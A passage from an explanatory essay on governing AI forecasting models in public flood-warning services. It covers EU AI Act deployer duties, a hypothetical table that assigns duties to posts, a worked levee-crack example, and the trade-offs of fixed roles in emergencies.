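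Article 25 of the Act could also discourage local corrections, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A flood service that retrains a bought model for its own river might therefore take on a much heavier legal burden than one that leaves the error alone. Changes that the provider planned in its original assessment do not count as substantial, so a service could ask the provider to include local recalibration in that assessment.

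These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most public warning systems are not listed in Annex III, so their operators would take on such duties only voluntarily or under national law.

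### One flood service's duties on a single page

The table shows how a hypothetical flood service might assign these duties. The service uses a contractor's AI model, with a simpler river model as a fallback. It would write the names of a person and a deputy next to each post. The numbers are illustrative, and a real service would set its own.

| Duty | Who decides | What starts a review | Deadline | Expiry |
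|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Head of river gauging | Someone moves or replaces a gauge, or a flood damages it | Mark doubtful readings within 24 hours and correct them within 30 days | Approval of the record ends every 30 September |
| Threshold | Chief hydrologist | A levee cracks, a fire burns the catchment, or two floods in a year stay below the threshold | Decide on a provisional threshold within 24 hours | 30 September, but a lowered threshold stays in force until someone decides |
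| Model update | Model manager | The contractor changes the model or its inputs, or errors pass an agreed limit two months in a row | Decide within 14 days | Approval ends after 12 months, or earlier if the inputs change |
| Test | Verification officer, who reports to the director | The chief hydrologist or model manager proposes a change | 7 days for a threshold, 30 days for a model | The result ends with the tested version |
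| Release | Duty forecaster, then the duty manager | The forecast crosses the threshold | 15 minutes, after which software issues the warning | The warning ends after 12 hours unless the forecaster renews it |

Suppose a crew finds a cracked levee at 9 a.m. on 3 June and logs it. The chief hydrologist has 24 hours to decide, and lowers the warning threshold from 4.0 to 3.5 metres, effective at once. Within a week, the verification officer checks the new threshold against the last five years of river levels and finds that the river passed 4.0 metres twice and 3.5 metres six times, so the service can expect a little less than one extra warning a year. If the levee is still weak on 30 September, the chief hydrologist has to renew the lower threshold and give reasons.

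If the river floods the town at 3.7 metres in August without a warning, an inquiry could also use the log to determine whether the crew failed to report the crack, the hydrologist failed to act, or the forecaster failed to release the warning. If the model's approval expires and nobody renews it, forecasters switch to the simpler river model and its own thresholds.

The main objection to fixed roles is that they slow down emergency corrections. Everyone in the office may see that a threshold is wrong but wait for the one person allowed to change it. A service with four employees can't easily fill five separate posts. People named in the table may also fear prosecution and issue needless warnings to protect themselves.

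The Noto earthquake is evidence against the first point, because the named authorities lowered their landslide thresholds the same day under an existing rule. In Valencia, the judge blames part of the delay on officials who knew too little about their own powers. But the Noto rule worked quickly because officials had foreseen that kind of emergency. In Puerto Rico, aftershock forecasters had to replace their model, and they could not have chosen the new one from a table of triggers.

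The flood service could therefore let any duty forecaster lower a threshold for 48 hours if they log the reason, but require a second person's agreement to raise one. This would cause some needless evacuations, which the service would have to accept in advance. A small service could combine most of the posts, as long as nobody tests their own change, and ask a neighbouring country's service to test changes. Fear of prosecution is harder to remove, but forecasters are better protected if they can show what they knew and why they acted than if the only record is a click.
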